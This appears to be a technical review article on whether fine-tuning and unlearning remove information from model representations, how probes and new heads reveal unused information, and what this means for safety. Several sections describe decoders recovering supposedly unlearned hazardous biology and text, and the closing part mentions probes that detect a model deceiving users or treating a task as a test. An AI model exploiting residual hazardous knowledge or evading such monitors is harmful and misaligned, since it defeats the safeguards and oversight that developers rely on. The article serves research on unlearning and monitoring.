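An auditor who has only a probe's score can report that race is decodable from the representation, along with the type of probe, its accuracy and the patients it was tested on. The auditor should include an untrained encoder's score as a baseline, and can also warn that anyone who obtains the vectors could infer patients' race. The auditor should not conclude from the score that the model is biased or uses race to diagnose. A low score wouldn't justify calling the model fair either, since its error rates may still differ between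 groups.

The auditor can measure those error rates, and the hospital can begin to address unequal ones, without knowing what the encoder holds or whether the model uses race. The measurement requires results for each group on the hospital's own patients, at the threshold it will use, with age and disease rates taken into account. If the groups differ at that threshold but not in AUROC, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining the model.

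## Do fine-tuning and unlearning remove what is no longer needed?

When developers adapt a pretrained encoder to a single task, much of the information it represents is no longer needed. Fine-tuning might remove some of this information as a side effect. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen training data or knowledge, for example because a person has withdrawn consent or the knowledge is dangerous. Either method can change a model's answers completely but its representations very little.

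### What fine-tuning did to BERT

Early work on BERT suggested that fine-tuning left most of its linguistic information in place. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on natural language inference, question answering and grammatical parsing, then probed for eight linguistic properties. No probing score fell by more than 2.9 points, while a randomly initialised BERT scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained one. Training on parsing raised the score for identifying types of phrase by 4.4 points. Fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors mainly in the top layers, and more for sentences like the fine-tuning data than for sentences from Wikipedia.

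Changes in probe scores are hard to interpret, however, as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed its upper layers for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning raised the probe's score by 5.4 points when the probe used only the vector passed to the classification head, but by 1.7 points when it used the average of all the vectors. Fine-tuning had probably moved existing information into the head's input vector more than it had added new information. Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews instead lowered the same two scores by 7.2 and 4.9 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether RoBERTa had lost information about word order or still stored it in a form that a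 linear probe could not extract.

How much information fine-tuning removes also depends on how long it runs. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, trained BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. With all 364,000 training pairs, a linear probe's accuracy at detecting swapped words fell from 83.2 to 54.1 percent in the last layer, close to guessing. With 1,000 pairs, it fell only to 80.2 percent. The difference came from the number of updates, not the variety of the examples. Accuracy was 73.3 percent after a single pass through the full collection and 73.2 percent after the same number of updates on only 7,000 pairs.

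Merchant and colleagues and Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same inference dataset, but the largest drop in probe performance was 2.2 points in the first study and 19.5 in the second. The studies probed for different properties, and Merchant and colleagues used small neural networks as probes while Mehrafarin and colleagues used linear ones. Either difference could explain the gap. The 2020 results therefore don't establish that fine-tuning always preserves what the new task does not need.

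### Fine-tuning meant to delete

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning could delete something a model had learned. They trained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then used three variants of fine-tuning to stop the models writing twists. At the lower of two learning rates, a probe on the intermediate layers could still detect twists about as well as before fine-tuning. At the higher rate, it did somewhat worse, but still better than a probe on a model that had never been trained on stories with twists.

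Brief retraining on stories with twists also brought the twists back quickly. Before retraining, 12 percent of one fine-tuned model's stories contained a twist, the same share as in the model that had never seen any. After 30 retraining steps, the share was 56 percent for the fine-tuned model and 31 percent for the other. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

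Old information can also survive because it is useful for the new task. In a simpler experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count the letter *a* in a string and then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that often had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model learned a shortcut for these strings, counting *a* and adding one, so it still used the count of *a* even though the intended task didn't require it. After fine-tuning, a probe could still recover the number of *a*s, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model much better at counting *a* again.

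### Image classes that only the head forgot

Developers usually judge unlearning by the model's outputs. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) also looked at the representations. They applied published unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget one or more classes, then trained a linear probe on the frozen encoder to recognise all the original classes.

One method retrains the model on the pictures it should forget, with random labels. This brought the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten classes below 1 percent in every test. The table shows the probes' accuracy on those classes, in percent. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs.

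| Collection | Classes forgotten | Original encoder | After random labels | Encoder never trained on these classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 60.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 46.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 66.1 | 57.8 | 30.4 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others, because an encoder that has never seen an aeroplane can still represent wings and sky, and a probe trained on labelled aeroplanes can use them. In the first row, 77.4 points of the 92.5 percent score are therefore not evidence of failed unlearning. The remaining 15 points are evidence that training on the class left something behind. For one CIFAR-100 class, the unlearned encoder scored lower than the one that had never seen the class, so that test gives no evidence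 that anything remained.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between outputs and probes to a change in the head. In a well-trained classifier, neural collapse gathers each class's vectors around their mean, and the head's weights for a class point towards that mean. Suppose the charity has only three families of birds, whose means are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with herons at (1, 0). If each weight vector equals its family's mean, a typical heron picture scores 1 for "heron" and −0.5 for each of the other families. Unlearning can reverse the heron weights to (−1, 0). The same picture then scores −1 for "heron", so the head does not choose "heron", although the picture's vector has not moved.

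They prove that one common method, which raises the loss on the forgotten class, turns the weights for that class away from its mean if neural collapse is complete and the encoder does not change. The same happened in the trained networks, while the other classes' weights stayed closely aligned with their means.

They also froze the encoder and applied the unlearning methods to the head alone. With random labels, accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the other nine was 93.4 percent, compared with 92.9 percent after retraining the whole network. Output accuracy therefore cannot show whether an encoder has stopped separating a class or has not changed.

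### A suppressed output in a very small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to follow by hand. Its encoder turns 16 numbers into four, and its head estimates the original 16 from those four. Each of the 16 numbers represents a feature that is present one time in ten, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. Because the 16 features share four dimensions, they overlap. In the main experiment, they fixed the encoder so that two features, A and B, push the representation in exactly opposite directions, then trained the head to stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing the other 15.

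If no other feature is present, the head's output for B is

ReLU(q(x_B − x_A) + b)

where x_A and x_B are the strengths of A and B, q is a positive weight and b is the bias, a constant that the head adds. Suppose q is 0.5 and b is −0.05. With B alone at strength 0.6, the output is 0.25. With A alone at 0.6, the sum is −0.35, which ReLU turns into zero, so the head can tell B from A. If training then lowers b to −0.6, the two sums become −0.3 and −0.9. Both outputs are zero, but the sums still differ.

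In 100 such networks, suppression lowered the head's average AUROC for detecting B to 0.505, about chance. Restoring only the bias to its earlier value raised the average to 0.815. In a similar set of 30 networks, the AUROC had been 0.853 before suppression. The recovery was useful but incomplete. At a threshold with about 1 percent false alarms, the restored output detected B in 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained it.

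A larger output does not by itself show recovery. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes visible the negative sums that ReLU sets to zero. In the example, the output for B becomes 0.3 on input B and 0.9 on input A, so it is higher when B is absent. The AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. A test of whether a model still detects something must therefore include inputs that lack it.

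No change to the head can recover distinctions that the encoder has merged. For example, a representation that depends on A and B only through x_B − x_A is the same for A alone at 0.3 as for A at 0.6 with B at 0.3. Because of the overlap, erasing B also damages information about A. When Samanta and colleagues used LEACE to remove B from the representation, the AUROC for B fell to 0.502, but the error in reconstructing A roughly doubled, whereas suppressing B in the head had not affected A at all.

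The encoder was fixed, so it could not have lost the information about B. The experiment therefore shows how a head can hide information, but not how often this happens in real training. The hiding also depended on ReLU. With GELU, a smooth activation function that does not set negative values to zero, suppression shrank the typical output for B to a twentieth of its size but left the AUROC at 0.851. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of the earlier network, which an outsider may not have.

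### When the encoder can change too

Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train along with the head. The next table gives the length of B's contribution to the representation and the AUROC of two kinds of probe for B, one linear and one that combined many decision trees. For the last column, the researchers added noise at 10 percent of the representations' typical size before suppression.

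| Training of the encoder | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| On all outputs, with B suppressed | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| On the 15 other outputs only | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| On B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

After the encoder had trained on all outputs, restoring the bias no longer helped, and linear probe accuracy fell to chance. Training on the 15 other outputs alone had almost the same effect, while training on B's output alone had little effect, so the instruction to suppress B was not the main cause.

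The reason is that B's contribution interferes with the other features. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues show that it adds

(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the loss on the other outputs. Here v is B's contribution to the representation per unit of strength, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training can lower this cost by shrinking v. But if v lies in a direction to which the other outputs do not respond, the cost is zero and training leaves it alone.

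Training removes surplus information when that information interferes with something the model still has to do. This is more likely when the representation has little spare capacity. Consistent with this, when Sevetlidis trained bird encoders on families, the narrow encoder lost much more information about species than the wide one.

The tree probes found a trace of B even after linear probes had failed, probably because none of the other 15 features is present in about 21 percent of inputs (0.9¹⁵). For those inputs, the representation is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that was always right on these inputs and guessed on all others would have an AUROC of about 0.69, close to the measured 0.72. The noise was much larger than the slight deviation from zero, which would explain why it reduced the tree probes to chance. Whether such a trace matters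 in practice depends on whether anyone can obtain the representations at full precision.

### Reading language models layer by layer

Language models are harder to test because the forgotten material is text rather than a label. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested several unlearning methods on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The material to forget included news articles, hazardous biology and biographies of invented authors. At each layer, they trained a small decoder to generate answers from the model's hidden states, using 80 percent of the questions for training and the other 20 percent for testing.

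The decoders generally recovered more than the models' own outputs revealed. On the news articles, three methods had almost eliminated word-for-word repetition in the output, but decoders on the hidden layers still reproduced a good deal of the text. On the biology questions, some models' answers revealed almost nothing, while the decoders extracted substantial content. The unlearning method RMU had done well against linear probes in earlier tests on this material but did poorly against the decoders.

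Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's output can reveal little or nothing about sensitive information that remains in its hidden state. A language model's head gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a change in the hidden state adds 2 to every score, the probabilities stay the same. More generally, suppose the sensitive information moves the hidden state along one direction, and a unit step in that direction changes the scores by a common amount plus at most ε. The output then reveals at most ε² times the variance of the movement. The information in the hidden state doesn't depend on ε, because the head comes after it. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but not that any particular unlearning method does so.

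Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder scores for a model that had never seen the material, a comparison that proved important for images. A decoder trained on most of the questions about an author or a news story might learn enough to guess some of the remaining answers. Some of the leakage they found is probably real, since unlearning usually starts from a model that knew the answers, but the amount is uncertain.

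Rupa and Andy (2026) used a stricter test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They took texts that language models can recite from memory, such as the opening of a common software licence, and for each one wrote a similar text that the model could not recite. They trained a linear probe to separate the memorised texts from the imitations and tested it on a pair it had not seen, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words. To check how much of its accuracy came from differences in style, they also measured how well a probe could separate two sets of imitations. The probe for memorised texts was more accurate by 0.19 to 0.35, averaged over layers, in three models of up to 7 billion parameters.

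In the smallest of these models, four published unlearning methods changed the output greatly but did not remove this signal. The surviving signal may not contain the text, however. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer, the probe's advantage there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited almost as well as before. The probe seems to detect that a passage is familiar, using information the model does not need in order to recite it.

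### Remedies that act on the representation

Gao and colleagues propose fixing the head's weights for each class at that class's mean vector, so that accuracy on a class can fall only if the encoder changes. The results varied widely with the unlearning method. With UNSIR, probe accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell from 85.3 percent with an ordinary head to 31.2 percent with the fixed one, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8 percent. But the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.5 to 12.9 percent. With random labels, the model's accuracy on the class was still 80.7 percent, so it had hardly forgotten the class.

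Gao and colleagues write that the remedy consistently lowers probe accuracy below that of a model never trained on the class, but in this test accuracy stayed above that level for two of the five methods. Very low accuracy is also a problem because it could reveal which class someone had tried to remove. An ordinary encoder that had never seen the class would score 77.4 percent, so a score of 31.2 percent would stand out.

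A faster approach leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small layer after it. In *Representation Unlearning* (2026), Almudévar and Ortega train this layer to keep the vectors of retained pictures in place and move those of forgotten pictures towards the average of the whole collection. After they removed ten classes of Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 0.6 percent on those classes and 58.7 percent on the others, compared with 59.7 percent on the others after retraining from scratch. The method was 233 times faster than retraining.

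The extra layer did less well at forgetting a random tenth of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, an attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training data was right 58.0 percent of the time before unlearning and 57.7 percent after, compared with 54.2 percent for a model retrained without those pictures. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the original representation still holds information about the forgotten data. The extra layer can therefore protect that information only from people without access to the encoder's own output.

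Reisizadeh and colleagues train decoders to extract the forgotten material from several layers of a language model while they train the model to make those decoders fail, much like the adversarial censoring of face classifiers. They then retrained the model briefly on some of the forgotten material to see how much came back. On news articles, the score for word-for-word memory rose to 26.8, which is 35 percent below the 41.3 for SAM, an earlier method designed to withstand such retraining. Their summary incorrectly gives the reduction as 61 percent. On the invented authors, the new method scored 20.4 after retraining, the same as a standard method. Even before retraining, the model still scored 13.0 there, about half of the original 26.7, although they describe its forgetting as perfect.

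Rupa and Andy's narrower method penalises only the difference between memorised texts and their imitations along the direction the probe uses, and finds that direction again every 25 training steps because it shifts as the model changes. On a 70-million-parameter model, this reduced recitation about three times as much as training the model to refuse. It kept 88.6 percent of the model's general ability, while refusal training kept 79.4 percent.

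In the same experiments, a probe's accuracy after this training could fall well below 50 percent, which an auditor could mistake for thorough erasure. But if a probe is right only 10 percent of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 90 percent of the time. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the same figure for shuffled labels. A variant of their method that constrains the average over all positions in the text did bring a newly trained linear probe down to chance in the middle layers, but it further reduced the model's general ability.

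## What does unused information say about what a model can do?

An encoder can hold information that its head doesn't use, as the image classifiers did after unlearning. The claim that such a model can do more than its answers show could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is in the representation. | A probe predicts it on new examples better than a suitable baseline. |
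| A new head could do the task. | A head trained on the frozen encoder does the task on new examples. To credit one stage of the encoder's training, one must also show that the head does worse without that stage. |
| The model itself can do the task. | The model gives right answers with its weights unchanged, though perhaps only with a different prompt or after several attempts. |

The linear probe that predicted species from Sevetlidis's wide family encoder is also a linear head for species, so its success shows that the encoder contains species information and that a new head could use it. The original classifier still can't predict species, because its head outputs only families. For a task with several steps, such as comparing two objects, decodable information may not be enough, because a new head would also have to learn the steps.

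### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Waterbirds is a dataset that researchers use to test whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Each picture is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a scene of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of this collection. They grouped the test pictures by bird and background and recorded accuracy on the group where the model did worst. They then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

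| How often training backgrounds matched the bird | Worst group, original backgrounds, % | Worst group, grey backgrounds, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The last row is evidence about the model itself, because the model kept its original head. A classifier trained without any birds on the wrong background misclassified most of the hardest group, but it recognised the birds almost perfectly when there was no competing background.

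Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the head's scores for a picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the head misclassifies it as a landbird. Against a grey background, the background coordinate is 0, so the same bird scores 1 and is classified correctly. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 would correct the first error without changing the encoder.

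Last-layer retraining is a way to look for such weights. The researcher trains the whole network as usual, then replaces its last layer with a new linear layer and trains only that layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the retraining ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that pushes the weights on unhelpful features toward zero. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after retraining.

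| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Inference between sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social or religious group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

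The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, and the misleading feature is a useful clue for most training examples.

A new head could use information that the old one had given too little weight, but the encoder had not necessarily learned that information from Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a new last layer on a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2 percent, compared with 92.9 percent after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. With a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, the figures were 94.0 and 94.3 percent. Networks that started from random weights did much worse. Most of the ability to classify Waterbirds images therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning on images with misleading backgrounds mostly preserved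 it. But on three other image datasets, including one of chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the features of every network they tested.

Retraining the last layer can also show what a training procedure changes. GroupDRO, one of the methods that narrowed the gaps in chest X-ray diagnosis, reached 90.6 percent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 68.8 percent for ordinary training in the same study. After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both models, the GroupDRO model reached 90.0 percent and the ordinary one 91.1 percent. GroupDRO had therefore improved how the model weighted its features more than it had improved the features themselves.

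### When a new head is not enough

Retraining the last layer works less well if the misleading feature always agrees with the label during training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested small networks that had not been pretrained on pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label, and the bottom half was a harder image that also determined the label. When the halves disagreed, the networks relied on the top digit and scored 0 percent on the worst group. A new last layer recovered the information in the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck.

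In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired photographs from four classes with digits that only partly identified the class. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore distinguished cats from dogs, but the network still needed the photograph to tell animals from vehicles. When Du later paired photographs and digits freely, the network classified 99 percent of dogs as cats if they came with the digit that had appeared with cats.

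| Network | Right class, % | Animal or vehicle right, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.2 | 96.8 |
| Same network, new last layer | 68.1 | 97.6 |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8 | 98.3 |

The new layer closed about half the gap in accuracy. The network had learned the distinction that the digit left open, but it had learned much less about the one that the digit settled. The last layer may still hold more information about cats and dogs than Du's linear head could extract, but a user with the same data and the same kind of head would not benefit from that extra information.

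Noise can also cause retraining to fail. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a linear network with one useful and one misleading feature. The best predictor on the training data gives the useful feature a share of the weight equal to

α = m² / (u² + m²)

where u² and m² are the noise variances of the useful and misleading features. If u² is 1 and m² is 4, the share is 0.8. If the noise levels are the other way round, it is 0.2. A narrow representation may store only this mixture of the two features. A new head can then restore the useful part to full strength only by multiplying the whole mixture by five, which also amplifies the misleading part.

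Ye and colleagues prove that when the useful feature has less noise, the error after long training and retraining is at most 1 + u²/m² times the best possible, which is less than double. When the useful feature has more noise, the error can be many times the best possible.

They found the same pattern on Waterbirds when they changed some of the labels so that the birds predicted them less reliably. They grouped the test pictures by background alone, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 95.0 percent with correct labels and 87.6 percent with 10 percent of labels wrong, which is twice the share of misleading backgrounds. A new head on the original pretrained encoder scored about 93 percent with the same noisy labels, so fine-tuning had made the birds harder for a new head to recognise. Freezing a quarter of the pretrained features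 and fine-tuning only the rest raised the result to 92.4 percent.

Retraining only the last layer is not enough to give a model some abilities. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than shape. On pictures whose texture and shape indicate different classes, a standard ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class in 21.4 percent of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures. In earlier work, training the whole network on those pictures had raised it to 81.4 percent.

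### Vision-language models and their own encoders

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It has a vision encoder, a small projector that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model accepts, and a language model that writes the answer. The language model acts as a very large head on the vision encoder.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models' answers with direct readouts from their vision encoders. In one test, a dot marks a body part on one animal, and the model must choose which of four lettered dots marks the same part on another. The direct readout compares the encoder's vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and picks the most similar. Five of the six tests used readouts like this, with no training, and the sixth, on which object is closer to the camera, used a trained head.

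They attached each of four vision encoders to the same language model and kept the encoders frozen, so the readouts and the full models used identical encoders. The table averages the results over the four encoders. The last column shows the results when the model received a blank image.

| Test | Guessing, % | Direct readout, % | Full model, % | Full model, blank image, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
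| Same part of another object | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Same point in another view | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Point with the same function | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Same artistic style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Odd object out | 25–33 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

On four of the six tests, the full models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, or slightly better. Their letter choices were also similar, which suggests that they often relied on the language model's tendencies instead of the image.

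The readouts show that the encoders hold the information and that a simple procedure can use it. But part of the ability comes from the procedure. In the matching tests, researchers specify where the dots are, which vectors to compare and how to choose between them. The language model has to find the dots, connect them to their letters and make the comparison itself. An untrained readout can't have learned the task from examples, but its designers may still have supplied some of the solution.

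To find where the full models fail, Fu and colleagues applied the readouts to the image vectors inside the projector and the language model. The readouts mostly kept working until the last layer, so the information was still present. They then trained up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task to test whether a better prompt would help. This produced only small gains, which is evidence against the claim that the models could already do the tasks with the right prompt.

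Fine-tuning helped more. Fu and colleagues separately trained the vision encoder, the projector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the language model's failure to use the visual information. This seems right, but the training may have taught the language model a new procedure instead of uncovering one it already had.

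Direct readouts also did better than the full models for Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose makers trained the vision encoders together with the other parts. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Lost, unused or rebuilt?

Other studies locate the loss in different places. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 study of questions about charts, reports that probes could read the correct coordinates of data points from the vision encoder even when the model's answer was wrong. Giving the model the coordinates in the prompt greatly improved its answers about one or a few points. The study therefore attributes the error to the handoff between the vision encoder and the language model. But supplying coordinates generally made answers worse when the question concerned a pattern across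 many points, so the handoff can't be the only problem. The models also fell short of perfect scores after fine-tuning.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found an earlier loss in LLaVA-OneVision, whose makers had fine-tuned its vision encoder. On all six tasks, the fine-tuned encoder's projected output did worse than the original encoder. In matching points between objects, for example, it scored 36.9 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for the original. The best image vectors inside the language model reached 46.1 percent, so the language model had added something useful. But on three tasks that involved outlining objects, even its best vectors did worse than the original encoder. Liu and colleagues chose the best vectors from all layers and attention heads, which favours the language model.

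They also report that in 33.3 percent of questions about artistic style, the language model held the right information but did not give the right answer. This figure should be compared with chance, because each question has only two possible answers. If the model answered at least half of the questions correctly, a readout that guessed at random would be right and the model wrong on up to a quarter of all questions.

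A different component can sometimes use information that the original one could not. CLIP, which matches images with captions, often fails on questions about spatial relations or fine detail. Li, Koh and Du (2025) found that generative vision-language models using the same vision encoder with the same weights were much more accurate on many of these tasks. The encoder therefore held more of the relevant information than one would infer from CLIP's errors.

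A language model can also rebuild information that is weak in the encoder's output. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify parts of animals, such as a cat's ear, from the vectors at the part's location. They applied the language model's output layer to those vectors and checked how highly it ranked the word "ear". They then blocked information from passing between the part and the rest of the image.

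Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, because the encoder had already combined the ear with its surroundings. Blocking it only in the encoder did less harm than blocking it in both places, which made most parts much harder to identify, because the language model largely made up the loss by using vectors from elsewhere in the image. A poor readout at one place in the encoder therefore doesn't limit what the full model can do.

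The best evidence that a model itself can do more comes from methods that don't change its weights. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the model's deep layers to find the relevant part of the image, then masked the input to highlight that part. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training. An outside procedure did the highlighting, so the result shows only what the model can do with that help.

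A model that answers wrongly may lack the right information rather than fail to use it. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave language models and vision-language models lists of line coordinates and asked how many rectangles and trapeziums the lines would form. The vision-language models did much better when given the drawing, but with only the text they did no better than comparable language models without visual training. Probes also found no more visual structure in their representations of the text than in those of the language models, although both kinds of model beat randomly initialised ones.

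Singh and colleagues then trained a model to compute the same internal vectors from the text as it would from the drawing. Its answers to the text version improved, although this training included no questions or correct counts. The training seems to have created a more useful representation rather than giving the model access to one it already had.

The order of processing also affects whether a model can use a fact it has learned. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. They argue that the model must first recognise who or what is in the picture and then recall the fact. If recognition comes too late in the network, the layers that retrieve the fact may already have run, so the model may fail to recall it when shown a photograph, even if it can state the fact in reply to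 a written question.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

Language models may hold facts that they do not state even in answer to written questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers to a question about it. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The measure is

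K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words in its output. Three were tested: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of generating "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that uses the model's hidden state for the question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A model is defined as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher K than every external one.

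One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, there were eight pairs. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
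| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues applied this method to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing, and used a language model to judge which answers were right. The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. If the best external K were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70.

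The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama. Llama's gap was small because the probability it assigned to "True" ranked the answers well. This score beat the other two external scores for every model, so all three models were better at checking an answer than at generating one. Asking a model to check a proposed answer therefore reveals some of the information that seems hidden when it answers a question.

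Some of the gap may come from the probe itself, because it learned from about 2,000 labelled questions while the external scores had no such training. To limit this, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and kept facts in the test questions out of its training data. They also compared answers to the same question, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which questions were hard for the model.

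The choice of training examples also helps. The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's first choices, and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would therefore do badly when the model almost never gave the correct answer.

These controls make it unlikely that the probe learned the test facts, but it could still have learned general signs of a good answer. The training and test questions covered the same four relations, so the probe might have learned what the name of a real record label tends to look like. Training the same probe on an untrained model, or on the words of the answers alone, would measure how well such signs predict correct answers. Fine-tuning a model on the probe's training examples to judge answers would give a fairer external score.

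The probe also needs a proposed answer, because it reads a hidden state that the model computes after processing both the question and the answer. Its success therefore doesn't show that the answer was decodable from the question alone. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For these questions, the model has information that helps to recognise the right answer but can practically never produce it by ordinary sampling.

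Gekhman and colleagues tested how much this information could improve the models' answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary first answer | 21.2 |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3 |
| Probe's choice among 1,000 samples | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0 |

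The probe helped the models gain 2.5 points on answers they had produced themselves. To gain the other 8.3 points, someone who knew the correct answer had to add it to the list.

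## What does surplus information change in a safety analysis?

Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of a model's training data to make the model harder to misuse, but the model may still contain information about that material. They also train probes to detect signs that a model is deceiving its users or treating a task as a test, but the information a probe can read may not affect the model's behavior.

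### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next word of a text. Anyone can download its weights. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The model's outputs poorly predicted how mutations affect human viruses, and earlier work had taken this as evidence that the model contained little information about them.

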